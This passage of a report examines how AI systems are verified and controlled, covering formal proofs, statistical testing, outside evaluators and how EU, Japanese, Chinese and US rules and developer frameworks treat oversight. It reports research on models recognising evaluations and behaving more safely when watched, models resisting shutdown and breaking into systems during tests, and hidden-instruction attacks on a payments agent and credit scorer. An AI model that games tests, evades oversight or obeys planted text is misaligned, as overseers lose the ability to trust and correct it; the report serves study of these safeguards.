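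Language models are harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the approach to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and tests whether its next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. At a distance of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. Even that result rests partly on testing, because the method relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. A smaller multiplier raised the figure to 54% but let some false certificates through. The guarantee also falls far short of what the bank needs, because a stranger who adds a sentence to an email changes the input by much more than 0.002.

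### Rice's theorem and systems built for checking

Faster computers and better tools will push back these limits, but they will not change a result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes decidable properties as the exception.

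The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this in every case. Suppose a checker could decide, for any agent, whether it would ever pay a stranger. For any program P and input w, we can write an agent that responds to every email by first running P on w and then paying a stranger. This agent would pay a stranger if and only if P finishes on w, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program finishes on any input. Since that is impossible, the checker cannot exist.

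Two works apply this reasoning to AI alignment. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) sketches a proof that no verifier can decide from an arbitrary model's code whether its outputs are aligned for every input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem as part of a broader argument that nobody can verify the alignment of a general intelligence.

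The theorem establishes less about a particular product than these titles suggest. It rules out a procedure that works for every program, but individual programs can still be checked, as the gas-bill network was in three steps. The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, and a provider can cap the number of words the model reads and writes. In principle, someone could then check the model by running it on every possible email within that limit.

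In practice, there are too many possible emails to check them all. GPT-2 builds text from 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that sees only a model's outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every one to be certain. The paper proposes restricting the inputs to a set whose structure a proof can use. A bank could do this by having the agent read only bills in a fixed electronic format, but its customers would lose the convenience of an agent that reads ordinary mail.

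More generally, engineers can work around Rice's theorem by building systems whose properties a checker can verify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a programme with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. Above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems are safe before using them.

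Part of the payments agent already suits this approach. The specification could be that no money goes to an unlisted account, and the world model could describe how the bank's server handles payment orders. An engineer could then prove that the server refuses any order to pay an unlisted account, whatever the language model writes. The proof is manageable because it doesn't require analyzing the language model.

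Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model for harder cases. A description of the bank's server does not include the work the tradesman did, so it cannot show that his €180 bill is false. A flawless proof based on a wrong description gives no protection. Constraining the language model instead can make it less useful. A Lipschitz bound, for example, limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* objects that this prevents the sharp switching between parts of the input that many tasks require. An agent has to react very differently to "pay" and "do not pay", although the texts are nearly the same. The disagreement is therefore about how many of the harms people care about can be expressed as limits on something simple, such as a payment order.

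### What clean tests allow

Where proof is unavailable, providers rely on tests. Suppose testers send the agent n emails with hidden instructions and it obeys none of them. If it obeys such an email with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

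After 3,000 clean trials, the agent may therefore still obey one hostile email in 1,000. If it receives a million of them a day across all customers, it could make 1,000 wrong payments a day. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. The testers would need three million clean trials to lower the limit to one wrong payment a day. A single failure among the trials would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

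The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers write 30 hostile emails and make 100 versions of each by changing names and amounts, the agent may treat all the versions of an email alike. In the worst case, the 3,000 emails count as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%. The result also applies only to the model they tested, so the provider has to start counting again when it updates the model.

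The trials must also resemble real use, because the rule applies only to the kind of email the testers sampled. Suppose one hostile email in 500 uses a trick that always works and that none of the testers knows. The testers could send 3,000 emails without a failure while real customers suffered 2,000 wrong payments a day, twice the supposed limit. Sending more test emails of the same kind would not reveal the problem, and fraudsters will make it worse by repeating any trick that works.

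Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make evaluations of advanced models informative about settings that were not tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

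### Models that recognise tests

A test can also misrepresent how a model behaves in real use if the model can tell it is being tested. An agent that avoids fraud only when an email looks like a test would pass every test but still pay strangers once deployed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family. The style of the model that wrote a transcript affects how test-like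 it seems, which biases the measurement, and the researchers only partly corrected for this.

They measured an ability, which a model may not use unless someone asks. Other researchers count how often models mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied experimental models with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the summary of a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), the rate rose from 1–2% to 20.6% with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The summary attributes the lower figure to a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the size of the rise is less certain than its end point. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a later case from Anthropic's own report, in which the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

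How often models remark that they are being tested depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own test environments, but warns that models may recognise a test without mentioning it. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, so ordinary tests could make a model look safer than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.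 Knecht and colleagues found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models say they are being tested.

The mere possibility that a model recognises a test can make the test unusable. The same source describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. For the payments agent, the best precaution is to build tests from real bills and advertisements, with a hostile sentence added. Adjusting the model's internal activity might also help, but this requires access to it.

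### Outsiders checking a developer's claims

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer allows them to see. With access only to outputs, an evaluator can send a model questions and count the failures. One wrong payment would refute a claim that the agent never obeys hidden text, but as with any test, the results are poor support for a claim that the agent is safe. Developers often withhold the model's written reasoning or provide only a summary, so *Propensity Inference* (2026) could check only a subset of the models it studied for mentions of being tested.

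Access to internals includes the weights, the activity inside the network as it runs, and the full written reasoning. An evaluator can use these to look for signs that the model has recognised a test, or to change the model's activity and see the effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. This let METR examine systems that the public could not yet use.

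Some claims concern the company more than the model, such as the claim that staff would notice if an agent sabotaged their work. An evaluator needs company records to check these claims. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to hide from the public.

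Such a review can go against the developer. In May 2026, METR judged that one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. The section also relied substantially on evidence that was not public, as METR noted, so readers of the published version would have had trouble assessing it fully.

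| Access | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model fails on chosen inputs | Why it failed, and whether it recognised the test |
| Internals | Signs of test recognition, and the effects of changing the model's activity | How staff use the model and respond to incidents |
| Company records | Training history, incidents and safety practices | Whatever the company excludes or never recorded |

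In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The pledges followed incidents in which both companies' models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and said it would pay for the work. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, contrasted this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators said embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

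On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved in, with desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive. METR states in its *Featured Research* list that it accepts no payment for such work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

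UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers told that independent experts have checked a model therefore need to know which tier those experts were in, because a developer that can block publication can leave the public with only the favourable reviews.

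Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of process, and that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary as well.

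CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors in October. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That matters to an embedded evaluator, who depends on staff to point out which of a company's many records are worth reading.

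### Verifiable without being controllable, and the reverse

Suppose a manufacturer puts one of the ACAS Xu networks into a sealed unit that steers a drone away from other aircraft, and nobody can switch the unit off or override it in flight. The drone's operator has no control point, but the network is still verifiable against specifications. With 13,000 parameters and five inputs, it is small enough for today's tools to settle every claim in the competition's set. A verifiable network can still be unsafe. The tools refuted 47 of the 186 claims, so the operator might know exactly which sensor readings lead to forbidden advice and still be unable to intervene when they occur.

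The payments agent can be the opposite case. Suppose the bank's server shows each payment to the fraud desk, holds it for five minutes and cancels it as soon as a clerk presses stop. The fraud desk can then control the agent, although nobody can prove what the language model will do with the next email, and tests can only give a likely upper limit on how often it goes wrong. The bank can still verify the control itself, because the hold and the stop command are ordinary software. An engineer can prove that the server releases no payment early and none after the clerk has pressed stop.

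## How laws and regulators write the two requirements

A law could make the fraud desk's hold and stop command compulsory by requiring the bank to hold each of the agent's payments for five minutes and cancel it if a clerk objects. An inspector could check this with a few test payments. AI laws are rarely this specific because the same wording has to cover software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers and recognises faces. They instead require effective oversight or "appropriate" accuracy, and someone else has to work out what that means for each product.

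Laws also differ in what they require. A law can require the system itself to have a capability, such as being able to stop. It can require people to carry out a procedure, such as a test or a review. Or it can require only a document in which a company describes what it does. A company could fully comply with a duty to publish its shutdown policy even if the policy were bad.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

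The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its main duties on control and verification apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, for example recruitment, credit scoring or remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other features). Others belong to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III does not list paying household bills, so these duties would probably not apply to the payments agent. They would apply to a lender's credit-scoring system, which is therefore a better test of the wording.

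The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the oversight duty, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The staff whom the lender assigns to this must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

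These abilities roughly match ISO/IEC's two conditions for controllability, because monitoring requires a system that represents its states and stopping requires one that accepts instructions. However, ISO/IEC allows the controller to be a machine, while Article 14 requires natural persons in that role.

Overriding a decision and stopping the system solve different problems. A clerk can override one wrongful rejection and leave the system running, but she needs to stop it if it has begun to reject everyone from one postcode. Whether stopping it is safe depends on what happens to pending applications. If they go to human staff, the applicants wait longer, but if the lender's software treats a missing score as a refusal, the people she was trying to protect are refused anyway.

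Several qualifications soften the duty. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", a phrase the European Commission omits from its plain-language summary above the article. Providers may also choose between building oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider could make the software hold every refusal until a clerk confirms it, or could write in the instructions that a clerk should review refusals. In the second case, the applicant would depend on the lender following the instructions.

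The article sets no minimum time for reviewing each application. If the system scores 1,000 applications an hour and one clerk supervises it, she has 3.6 seconds for each. A regulator could reasonably deny that this is effective oversight, but could not cite a required minimum.

The most precise rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can check this from records. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

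Legislators intended oversight particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Providers and deployers who breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The loan applicant cannot override the score herself, but she can ask the lender to explain the system's part in a decision that significantly affects her, and she can complain to a market surveillance authority.

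Overseers also need to understand the system, and the EU has relaxed its wording on this requirement. Article 4 originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends that article because the legislators concluded that the duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. Companies must now take measures to help develop AI literacy, a change much like the Japanese drafters' move from "ensure" to "pay attention" in 2017. For high-risk systems, deployers must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

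### Logs and accuracy figures

The Act has no article on verifiability, but its rules on logs and accuracy partly address it. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. Beyond that, traceability need only be appropriate to the system's purpose, so the provider of the credit-scoring system has to decide whether to log each applicant's data, the score, the model version or all of them.

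Legislators set minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. This helps people the system has wrongly identified, because an investigator can compare the input with the match.

The minimum logs are much less help in finding people the system missed. Suppose police compare 10,000 faces with a watchlist and get 20 matches. An investigator could use the logs to check all 20 but could not tell how many wanted people were among the other 9,980. Keeping every face would solve that problem, but it would also create a police record of thousands of innocent passers-by.

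Article 15 comes closer to verification against a specification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The standard is therefore relative, and a mediocre credit-scoring system may comply if every other one on the market is also mediocre.

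Testers can check a declared accuracy figure, but it may reveal little about how well the system works. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 loan applicants would fail to repay. A system that predicts that everyone will repay is right 950 times, so its provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 95%, even though the share of defaulters it detects is zero.

The provider must name its metric, but the Act does not prescribe one. The Commission must work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, though the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15* again qualifies this duty with "as appropriate".

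The cybersecurity duty includes measures against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and against adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. If the lender's system reads applicants' letters, an applicant might use white type to hide an instruction to give a high score. A provider that had never tested for this would struggle to argue that its system was appropriately secure.

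Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Defining the thresholds first prevents a provider from picking ones the system has already met in testing. But the provider still chooses the thresholds, and someone must still judge the remaining risk acceptable.

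### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, with entry into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Providers of Annex III systems would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026. They now have until 2 December 2027, and providers of Annex I systems have until 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

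The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union cited delays in preparing standards as one reason for amending the Act. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that translate a law's general requirements into specific ones. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC's specification on controllability does not have this status, so following it may help a provider design a stop command but creates no presumption of compliance.

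Until the standards exist, a provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or "effective" oversight requires, and may find out it was wrong only when a regulator or court says so. Delaying the requirements avoids that uncertainty, but it also means a loan applicant has to wait sixteen months longer for a right to have a competent person oversee the system that scores her.

The wording may also vary by product. The Omnibus empowers the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements for an Annex I product where they overlap with existing safety legislation that gives at least as much protection. The rule on how someone can stop a medical device could therefore come from medical-device law.

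An AI component in a regulated product can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component, but not every AI component is one. In the Omnibus, the legislators explained that AI performs a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not. The provider's own description of its product therefore has considerable influence over which duties apply.

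### Where the EU requires safeguards that work

The Omnibus also contains a firmer demand for technical control. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for this. The provider of a general image generator can also break the ban if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

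The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union list cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment must cover foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider therefore needs controls and evidence that they work. A line in the terms of use asking users not to make such images would hardly be enough. Breaches of the Act's prohibitions carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

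The legislators took account of how much control a provider keeps after release. A company that offers its image generator through a website may have to provide ways to report and follow up misuse. If someone circumvents the safeguards on a downloadable model, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model. This standard allows for the difficulty of reaching private copies, but it also requires less correction from providers that have given up more control.

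Providers of general-purpose AI models, which other companies can build into many different products, have separate duties. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these providers in July 2025. Those that don't sign it can show in another way that they comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models. Its signatories commit to a written framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control, and to criteria set in advance for deciding whether those risks are acceptable. They also report to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

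The code is mostly a set of procedures. Signatories must put safeguards in place, but they can largely choose which ones, and the code does not require them to give a bank that builds a payments agent on their model its own stop command. The code itself carries no fines, though the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the underlying duties in the Act.

### Japan's return to "ensure"

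Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, asks companies to "ensure controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", including through periodic and objective monitoring. This restores the verb "ensure", which the Conference toward AI Network Society dropped in 2017. How much control is necessary depends on the characteristics and purpose of the AI, and on how severe and likely any violation of rights would be. The current version, 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, is still not legally binding.

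The ministries now place controllability under safety, alongside reliability and robustness, rather than treating it as a separate principle. They also added people's minds to the lives, bodies and property that the 2017 safety principle already covered. Safety is no longer limited to harm through physical devices, so it now clearly covers the fraudulent bank transfer, which fitted the 2017 principle poorly. Companies should also develop, provide and use AI only within the range they can control, to prevent harm from uses outside its intended purpose. For the payments agent, this could mean not letting it handle share trades if nobody has designed controls for them.

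The same list, however, includes accepting a risk as a possible response, along with avoiding, reducing or transferring it. A bank that analysed the risk of false bills and decided to accept it could claim to have followed that item of the guidelines. The ministries say AI governance aims to manage risks at levels acceptable to stakeholders, but they do not specify who represents the stakeholders when they disagree.

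Verifiability still comes under transparency, and now means that companies should log training processes, inference processes and the rationales of decisions, as far as the amount and content of the data allow. This is broader than the 2017 draft, which covered only inputs and outputs, though the ministries give those as their example. Rationales are also hard to record accurately. For example, a payments agent can log that it paid €900 because an invoice was due, even if hidden text caused the payment.

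When companies choose how often to log and how long to keep the records, they should consider whether the logs would help find the cause of an accident, prevent another or establish liability for damage. These purposes require different retention periods. An engineer may need yesterday's log to repair the agent, while a customer who discovers a series of small thefts after two years needs logs from when the thefts began.

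Developers should also keep work records for later verification, because a system's performance may change once people start using it. They should document their development processes, data collection and algorithms, as far as possible in a form that third parties can use for validation. The ministries add that developers need not disclose all of these documents, so what outsiders can check still depends on the company.

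Under the guidelines' security principle, companies should also prevent unauthorised people from altering or stopping an AI system. A stop command that anyone could send would protect the account holder from an agent that is out of control, but it would also let a blackmailer halt a hospital's or a bank's software. Controllability therefore requires the system to follow instructions from authorised people and reject all others. The ministries acknowledge that companies cannot eliminate every vulnerability in their AI systems.

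In an appendix on AI agents, the ministries warn that complex mechanisms make agents harder to control and that agents may take unintended actions, according to the summary in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), published by a Japanese law firm. They recommend building in human judgement and applying "least privilege", which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. For the payments agent, that could be permission to pay listed companies but no access to the savings account. Little other advice in these texts is concrete enough for an engineer to implement directly.

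The guidelines are addressed to businesses. Under them, the software company is an AI developer, and the bank, which builds the agent into a service for its customers, is an AI provider. The account holder and her husband are both "non-business users", a category that includes people who use AI privately and people who are affected by it without using it. Companies should consider the interests of non-business users, but a footnote warns these users that they may suffer damage if they do not follow the instructions and precautions they receive from companies using AI, and the husband has received none.

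The guidelines carry no penalty, but the ministries warn that companies society considers careless may lose business. This deterrent works only if people can find out which companies have been careless. The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan began in 2023, is one voluntary source of such information. Developers use it to report how they follow a shared code of conduct, whose list of risks includes models that copy themselves. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese.

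The OECD, for which the Conference partly wrote its 2017 draft, now has a more direct principle on control. Its revised AI Principles of 2024 call for mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Decommissioning means taking the system out of service, which goes further than pressing a stop button. A bank can safely decommission a system that pays its customers' bills only if it has another way to pay them. The principles also call for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions. They do not specify who should hold the power to override, and governments that adhere to them face no penalty for falling short.

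### Two meanings of "controllable" in China

Chinese regulators used the word "controllable" in a different sense for years before they applied it to AI. In 2014, China's banking regulator set out to have banks replace much of their equipment with "secure and controllable" (安全可控) technology. Its rules would have required suppliers to hand over source code. American business groups wrote to the Chinese leadership in January 2015, calling the approach overly broad and opaque, and the regulator suspended the rules that spring. In August 2016, more than forty business groups from several countries also protested against China's draft cybersecurity laws.

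A foreign supplier could not design a product to be "secure and controllable" if it did not know whether this meant passing a security test, revealing its code or being Chinese. The uncertainty favoured domestic suppliers, because a cautious bank would buy from the company least likely to fail the requirement.

China's trial measures for reviewing network products, in force from June 2017, made the phrase more specific. Reviewers were to assess a product's security and controllability, including the risk that someone could illegally control, interfere with or interrupt it. They were also to consider whether the supplier could use its position to collect users' data illegally, or exploit users' dependence on the product to harm their interests. Operators of critical infrastructure had to submit purchases that might affect national security for this review. The authorities could fine an operator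 up to ten times the purchase price for using a product that had failed the review or had not undergone it.

Control here means the power that companies, and the states behind them, have over one another. The bank in the payments example would ask whether the foreign software company could read its customers' mail, switch the agent off during a dispute or raise the price once the bank could no longer manage without it. An agent could pass this review even if it followed instructions from anyone who wrote to it. A foreign supplier whose agent stops instantly on the customer's command could still fail, because the supplier can withdraw the service.

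In AI ethics review, "controllability" is closer to its engineering meaning. Draft measures that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published for comment in August 2025 include controllability and trustworthiness among the criteria for reviewing AI projects. Reviewers look at how the system behaves rather than what the supplier intends. The value of the review still depends on what reviewers ask to see. For example, a committee learns more from watching someone use a stop command than from reading a description of it.

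The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025, goes further and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It is guidance and has no sanctions of its own. The older concern, dependence on foreign chips and software, remains a political issue in China, so a foreign firm that reads "controllable" in a Chinese text still has to work out whether the word refers to control over the AI system or independence from foreign suppliers.

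### What American states require developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect model weights. The framework must also cover risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model circumvents their oversight. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the outside evaluators' role in them.

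The law does not require a shutdown mechanism, but it does require developers to follow the framework they have published, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer whose framework says it can shut down every internal agent within a minute is in breach if it cannot. One that writes only that it "maintains appropriate shutdown procedures" is much safer legally, so cautious lawyers have a reason to remove the details that would let outsiders check the claim. Competition and public criticism may push the other way, because a vague framework is embarrassing if rivals publish precise ones.

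Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, in most cases within 15 days. These include cases in which loss of control of a model causes death or injury. The reports can reveal failures that a developer's framework did not anticipate, though they arrive after the harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Both states' laws give the public information about developers' safety practices, but they give a bank customer no new way to control the products built on those developers' models.

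Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond publication by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what it wrote, which readers of a website cannot. An audit of paperwork might confirm that a developer held every shutdown drill it promised. But the auditor would need access to the model and its logs to find out whether the shutdown works against a model that recognises drills.

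### Capability, procedure or document

| Text | Who controls or checks | Standard | Sanction | Mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Staff assigned by the deployer | Effective oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Capability |
| EU, Article 12 | Provider, deployer and authorities, through logs | Traceability appropriate to the purpose | Same | Capability |
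| EU, Article 15 | Provider tests, deployer reads the declared figures | "Appropriate level", state of the art | Same | Capability and document |
| EU general-purpose code | Provider, outside evaluators, AI Office | Criteria the provider sets in advance | None in the code, fines under the Act | Procedure |
| Japan's guidelines | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Severity and likelihood of harm | None | Capability and logs, as advice |
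| OECD principles | Not specified | "As appropriate" | None | Capability, as advice |
| China's 2017 product review | State reviewers | Risk to national security and users | Fine of up to ten times the price | Procedure |
| California and New York | State officials and the public | The developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Document |

Only the EU has a general duty to build in ways for humans to control AI systems, backed by substantial fines, and it has postponed that duty. Japan and the OECD ask for similar capabilities but cannot compel anyone to provide them. China's product review is compulsory for the purchases it covers, though it was designed mainly to protect buyers from suppliers. The Californian and New York laws are enforceable, but what a developer must do under them depends largely on what it has chosen to write.

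A document can sometimes protect people more than a capability. For example, a published test result that leads a bank not to buy a system may do more good than a stop button on a system that nobody monitors. Documents also cost less to require and can cover risks that engineers cannot yet control. But a document protects people only if someone with power over the system reads it and acts, whereas a cap on payments protects customers even if they have never heard of it.

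None of the AI texts compared here would penalize the bank for giving the account holder an agent that she cannot stop. The payments agent is probably not high-risk in the EU, Japan's advice carries no penalty, and the American laws apply only to the developer of the underlying model, if that developer is large enough. Payment law may still help the account holder recover stolen money.

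## What developers mean by control, and what tests of it show

California's law makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the law's effect depends largely on what they write in them. OpenAI and Google base their frameworks on what a model can do, and most of their rules about control apply only once a model could cause severe harm. Anthropic relies more on regular risk reports. All three companies first published their frameworks voluntarily and have revised them repeatedly.

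### Thresholds and the safeguards behind them

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The thresholds mainly cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

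OpenAI first had to apply the upper threshold in August 2026. After internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was cautious in acting on a possibility it had not confirmed. But in April 2025, a critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical. Reaching the threshold meant OpenAI needed stronger controls, but sixteen months after that criticism it was still defining and installing them, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it planned to revise the framework.

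OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for the Californian law and the EU AI Act. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models that OpenAI only uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

Google calls its equivalent thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025, the company drew attention to the risk that models might resist being shut down (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (2026), adds "tracked" levels in some fields. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, also describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so people at Google decide how much risk is tolerable. *Google DeepMind's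 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, welcomes the tracked levels but says that the governance section is thin and that the company still relies on its own judgement.

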